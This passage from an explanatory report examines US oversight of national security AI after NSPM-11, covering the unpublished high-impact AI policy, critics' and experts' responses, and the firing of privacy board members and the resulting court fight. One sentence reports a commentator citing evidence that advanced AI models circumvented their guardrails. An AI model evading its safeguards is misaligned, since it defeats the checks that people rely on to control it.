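A policy consistent with M-25-21 might still not require an inventory of military AI. If it copied M-25-21's exemptions for Defense and the intelligence community, only civilian departments that run national security systems would have to produce inventories. It would also adopt M-25-21's narrower test for high-impact AI, so fewer systems would need safeguards. But the public could learn more about waivers, because M-25-21 requires published summaries and the Framework required only totals. The words "to the extent appropriate" let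 OMB and the committee choose among these provisions.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no news report appears to have announced the policy or the classified annex. OMB and the committee could have issued the policy without publishing it, so the public cannot tell whether agencies still have to keep even an internal inventory of their high-impact AI in national security systems.

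A week after NSPM-11, the White House used NSPM-12 to re-establish the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the two bodies responsible for the AI policy. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, this was the committee's first update in more than 35 years. The committee also received several cybersecurity tasks with deadlines of 30 to 120 days. These may have taken time away from the AI policy, but there is no direct evidence that they delayed it.

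If the policy has not come out, agencies have had no government-wide duty to report on high-impact AI in these systems since 5 June, when the rescission took effect. The 2007 law still requires privacy and civil liberties officers to report on their work, but the instruction to include AI waivers ended with the Framework.

### Responses to NSPM-11

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected within days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC contrasts the memorandum with the Framework, which prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum safeguards.

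The text of NSPM-11 supports much of this objection. It requires testing to ensure that AI is secure and reliable, but has no equivalent of the Framework's steps for assessing the risk to people's rights. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance is already illegal. Some of the Framework's prohibitions had the same weakness, such as its ban on using AI to "unlawfully disadvantage" people because of their race or religion. Others applied whether or not the conduct was already illegal, such as the ban on letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim.

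EPIC does not discuss section 3(c), which could restore some of what was lost. A policy modeled on M-25-21 would presumably require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and provide human review where appropriate. EPIC's objection therefore applied more strongly to the rules in force on 5 June than to the system NSPM-11 was supposed to create. The objection has grown stronger since September because the public still has no policy to examine.

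EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to laws "safeguarding the privacy of American citizens", when constitutional rights and privacy protections extend to noncitizens who are U.S. persons. The wording probably changes nothing legally, because the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution's protections, without limiting these to citizens, and to carry out its orders "consistent with applicable law". EPIC itself notes that the executive branch has no authority to ignore the rights of noncitizens.

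The wording could still affect what officials pay attention to. NSPM-11 directs commanders to ensure that accountability keeps pace with rules on the privacy and civil liberties of citizens, and does not mention those of noncitizens. The Framework had explicitly included AI that affected U.S. persons or immigration decisions. Many people affected by immigration decisions are not citizens, and a department that handles immigration can run both civilian and national security systems.

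Other specialists saw less of a break with Biden's policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published separate assessments by two of them in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and sensibly places accountability with the people who already have authority. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change". Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, likewise told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break".

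Horowitz helped write the Biden-era policies, so he had no obvious reason to play down their loss. But he and Shanahan were mainly discussing human responsibility, testing and the rules for autonomous weapons, on which the two administrations' texts are fairly similar. Their judgment applies less well to disclosure, because NSPM-11 omits every publication duty in the Framework. The policy ordered by section 3(c) may or may not have restored them.

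Horowitz questioned whether the administration would carry out the memorandum faithfully. He wrote that the White House had spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no constraints, and that accountability through the chain of command depends on leaders who respect checks and balances. This is also a reason for publishing reports, which would let outsiders judge the administration's conduct without relying on its word.

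Klare goes further than Horowitz and considers NSPM-11 a sign of growing caution. He cites its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance, and attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced AI models had circumvented their guardrails. Klare is comparing NSPM-11 with Trump's earlier statements on AI, which emphasized deregulation. Compared with the document it replaced, NSPM-11 looks less cautious, since the Framework already required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and to use it only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

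In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum's plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

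Nguyen and Horowitz also want Congress more involved. Nguyen proposes that the yearly defense and intelligence bills include the surveillance ban, the memorandum's accountability mechanisms, and money for independent evaluation of AI. A later president could not undo a statute as easily as Trump rescinded NSM-25. Neither Nguyen nor Horowitz calls for restoring the public waiver totals or publishing an inventory.

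## The removal of members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe AI waivers in reports that also went to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), so the board could have learned which high-impact systems were running without a normal safeguard. But President Trump had removed three of the board's four members by April 2025, when agencies had to start applying those safeguards.

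### What the board is for

Congress created the board in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. In 2007 Congress rebuilt it as an independent agency within the executive branch, with five members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a summary of the statute, lists the board's main duties as reviewing the executive branch's counterterrorism rules and programs, checking that officials consider privacy and civil liberties when designing them, and appearing before Congress on request.

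Agencies must give the board the records it needs, including classified ones, and the board must publish its reports as far as it can without revealing classified information. The board cannot order an agency to change or stop a program, so its influence depends on what it tells Congress and the public. Its 2014 report on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records helped persuade Congress to end that program the following year.

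These powers could have been useful for overseeing AI in national security systems, which has no public inventory. Board members with security clearances could ask an intelligence agency how it used a particular AI tool, check the answer against the agency's records, and publish whatever was not secret. Even with all its members, the board could not have replaced an inventory, because it studies a few programs at a time, often for years, and its remit is counterterrorism, which leaves out much of what the military does with AI.

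### The removals and the quorum

In January 2025 the board had one vacancy and four members: three Democrats (the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, along with Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc) and one Republican, Beth Williams. On 21 January a White House personnel official emailed Felten and LeBlanc that they had two days to resign or be fired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the later court case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Neither resigned, and on 27 January the board announced that the White House had fired all three Democrats. EPIC (2025) noted that the administration had offered no basis for the firings.

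The board needs three members for a quorum. The Chicago radio station WLS-AM reported that Franklin was due to leave that week anyway. The other three members would have been enough. Felten's term was due to end on 29 January 2025, but members may stay for up to a year after their terms end, and LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Without the removals, the board could probably have kept its quorum for another year.

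A board without a quorum can't start new projects or formally close existing ones, although its staff may continue work that the members have already approved, The Record reported. After the removals, the board said in a statement that the agency had "significant ability to continue functioning" with its full staff and Williams. It had previously worked without a quorum for several years and has a written policy for such periods, which the government later filed in court.

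### The report on airport facial recognition

The board's main unfinished work on AI was a review of the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) use of facial recognition to verify travelers' identities at airport checkpoints. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), the members were reviewing a report on the program and preparing the board's semi-annual report to Congress when the White House removed them. In *Watching the Watchers*, a February 2025 interview with Tech Policy Press, LeBlanc gave the facial recognition report as an example of something the board could not publish without a quorum.

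The board's report on the TSA's use of facial recognition still came out in May 2025, as a staff report. Past and present staff wrote it, and Williams released it without a board vote, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. The report said that facial recognition must remain optional for passengers, and it called for more transparency and better procedures to protect their data and improve accuracy. The TSA, however, planned to extend the technology to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory", according to a document from Senator Jeff Merkley that The Record quoted.

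The report also found that Homeland Security's chief privacy officer had not reviewed the program, although a department directive required it. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary, Improve Transparency* (2025) adds that it was unclear whether the directive was still in force. Readers of the department's AI inventory would have been unlikely to learn of the missed review, because the inventory form has no question about whether officials skipped a required review.

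LeBlanc was therefore too pessimistic about whether the public would see the findings. But a staff report gives only the staff's conclusions, so readers cannot tell whether board members of both parties would have supported its recommendations, and an agency can more easily ignore those recommendations. After publication, it was unclear whether the TSA or Homeland Security had accepted any of them.

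### The case in the district court

LeBlanc and Felten sued on 24 February 2025. Franklin did not join them (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The main dispute was whether the President may dismiss members at will, which the statute does not specify. The 2004 version said members served at the pleasure of the President. Congress removed those words in 2007 but did not add a rule that members could be dismissed only for cause.

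The plaintiffs argued that every feature of the 2007 design implied such a rule. Their *Complaint* (2025) says that members could not give Congress "candid, independent advice" if they feared losing their jobs for criticizing the executive branch, and that Congress would then lack the information it needs to decide whether to change counterterrorism laws. The plaintiffs also alleged that the firings were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties.

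Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the two fired members on 21 May 2025. He accepted that the statute contains no explicit limit on removal, but found that the board's structure and function clearly showed that Congress intended one. He also held that this limit was constitutional. His order declared the firings void and barred the board's staff and Williams from treating the two men as having left. The board then had three members again, at least formally.

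### The appeal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The government appealed within days. On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order while the appeal continued, which removed the two men again. On 18 July the full court declined to reconsider that decision.

*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit order suspending the ruling, sets out the case for the President. Board members report only to him, which makes them "principal officers", and he can generally remove such officers at will. Congress must state any exception in very clear language. The Supreme Court has occasionally inferred an unwritten exception, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a 1950s commission that ruled on war claims. The privacy board only analyzes and advises. The judges added that a court order protecting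 such officials from the President cuts a link between voters and the person they elected. NSPM-11 later relied on a similar idea when it made accountability for AI run through the chain of command.

The Justice Department made the argument about the statute's silence more sharply in its August brief. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) quotes the brief as calling it "particularly implausible" that Congress substantially rewrote the law in 2007 and created a limit on removal without writing it down. Twenty states and the Arizona legislature filed a brief supporting the government.

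The government has the stronger textual argument, since Congress has written limits on removal for many other agencies but not for this one. The plaintiffs' account fits the board's purpose better. Congress took the board out of the President's own office, deleted the words that let him dismiss members freely, and required members from both parties. It's hard to see why Congress would have done all this if the President could remove the other party's members on his second day in office. However, under the clear-language rule that the appeals judges applied, an argument from purpose is unlikely to be enough.

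According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025), the court had scheduled oral argument for 28 October 2025, but on 1 October it took the case off the calendar until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In December a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Trump's firing of officials at the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. The judges held that those officials exercised the kind of executive power the President must be able to control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The officials had explicit statutory protection against removal, which the privacy board's members lack.

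The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. It held that Congress may not limit the President's power to remove FTC commissioners, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court based its reasoning on the kind of work the FTC does. The commission issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court treated all of these as executive power.

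The privacy board oversees government agencies, not private parties, and cannot compel those agencies to change a program. The Supreme Court declined in *Slaughter* to define the limits of executive power, so LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that the decision does not cover a purely advisory body. But *Slaughter* makes Walton's constitutional holding harder to defend, because it removes the main precedent for independent boards. Stressing the board's advisory role also makes it look less like the bodies that decide cases, for which the Court has been willing to infer protection from removal. Nor does *Slaughter* remedy the statute's lack of explicit removal protection, an issue on which the appeals judges had already sided with the government.

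The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to protect the board. James was writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a D.C. Circuit panel was considering removals at two obscure government boards, probably including the privacy board. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

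A win for the plaintiffs would no longer restore the quorum. Felten could have stayed only until 29 January 2026, even under Walton's order. If LeBlanc returned, the board would have two members, him and Williams, and would need another appointment before it could open an investigation.

### The board since the removals

Williams was the only member named on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page in mid-November 2026. The page shows that the agency has kept working. In 2026 it published a staff report on Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. It has also produced a staff report on the FBI and held a forum on "debanking", in which banks close customers' accounts. None of the three appears to be mainly about AI.

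PCLOB has itself had to comply with the civilian AI rules. In its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it reported that it used no AI covered by M-25-21 and would reconsider the matter when it had a quorum.

### Responses from civil-liberties groups and Congress

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected before the resignation deadline. Its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, called the move an "effort to shoot the watchdog". The group pointed out that the Senate had confirmed all three Democrats by voice vote, with support from both parties. It also warned that the board would lose the ability to start investigations and issue reports. The board's staff has issued reports since then, so the warning about reports was only partly right.

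EPIC asked Congress to delay confirmations until the White House nominated people to fill the empty seats. On 3 February 2025 it joined more than two dozen other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, in a letter to Congress published by the Brennan Center (2025). The signatories asked lawmakers to restore the board's independence and to step up their own oversight in the meantime. They also warned that weakening the board made European courts more likely to strike down the agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from Europe to the United States, because the agreement relies partly on the board's oversight of American surveillance.

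Senator Ron Wyden led 11 members of Congress in a brief that made a similar argument and asked the appeals court to uphold the board's independence, according to his office's *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence*. They called the board indispensable to congressional oversight of surveillance, especially under Section 702.

Congress could write an explicit limit on removal into the board's statute, but after *Slaughter* a court might find it unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as another way to restrain agencies that a president now controls, because an agency without a quorum may be unable to act. That could work for a regulator, but the board's job is to examine the executive branch, so a quorum rule lets a president who dislikes its work stop much of it by removing members and nominating nobody.

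### What oversight remains

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own departments, can examine classified AI systems. They usually publish their unclassified reports, while classified findings go to the department and to Congress. Trump weakened their position too by firing a number of them in January 2025. Unlike the privacy board, they have no specific duty to protect civil liberties in counterterrorism, and a report on an AI system may cover only its cost or performance.

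The agencies' privacy and civil liberties officers have that task, and must publish their reports as far as secrecy rules allow. But they work for the heads of the agencies they oversee, and they don't always do what their own department requires, as the missed review of the TSA's program shows. The public learned of that lapse from the privacy board's staff.

The intelligence and armed services committees of Congress can demand extensive information from the agencies, and they control the agencies' budgets. But they receive most classified information in closed sessions, so outsiders often can't tell whether a committee has asked about a particular AI system. The board used to give lawmakers a detailed public account that they could cite in open debate.

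A special court also reviews Section 702 surveillance in secret, and the government must release the court's significant rulings after removing sensitive details. By late November 2026, one such ruling was 72 days overdue, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued to obtain it while Congress was considering whether to renew Section 702.
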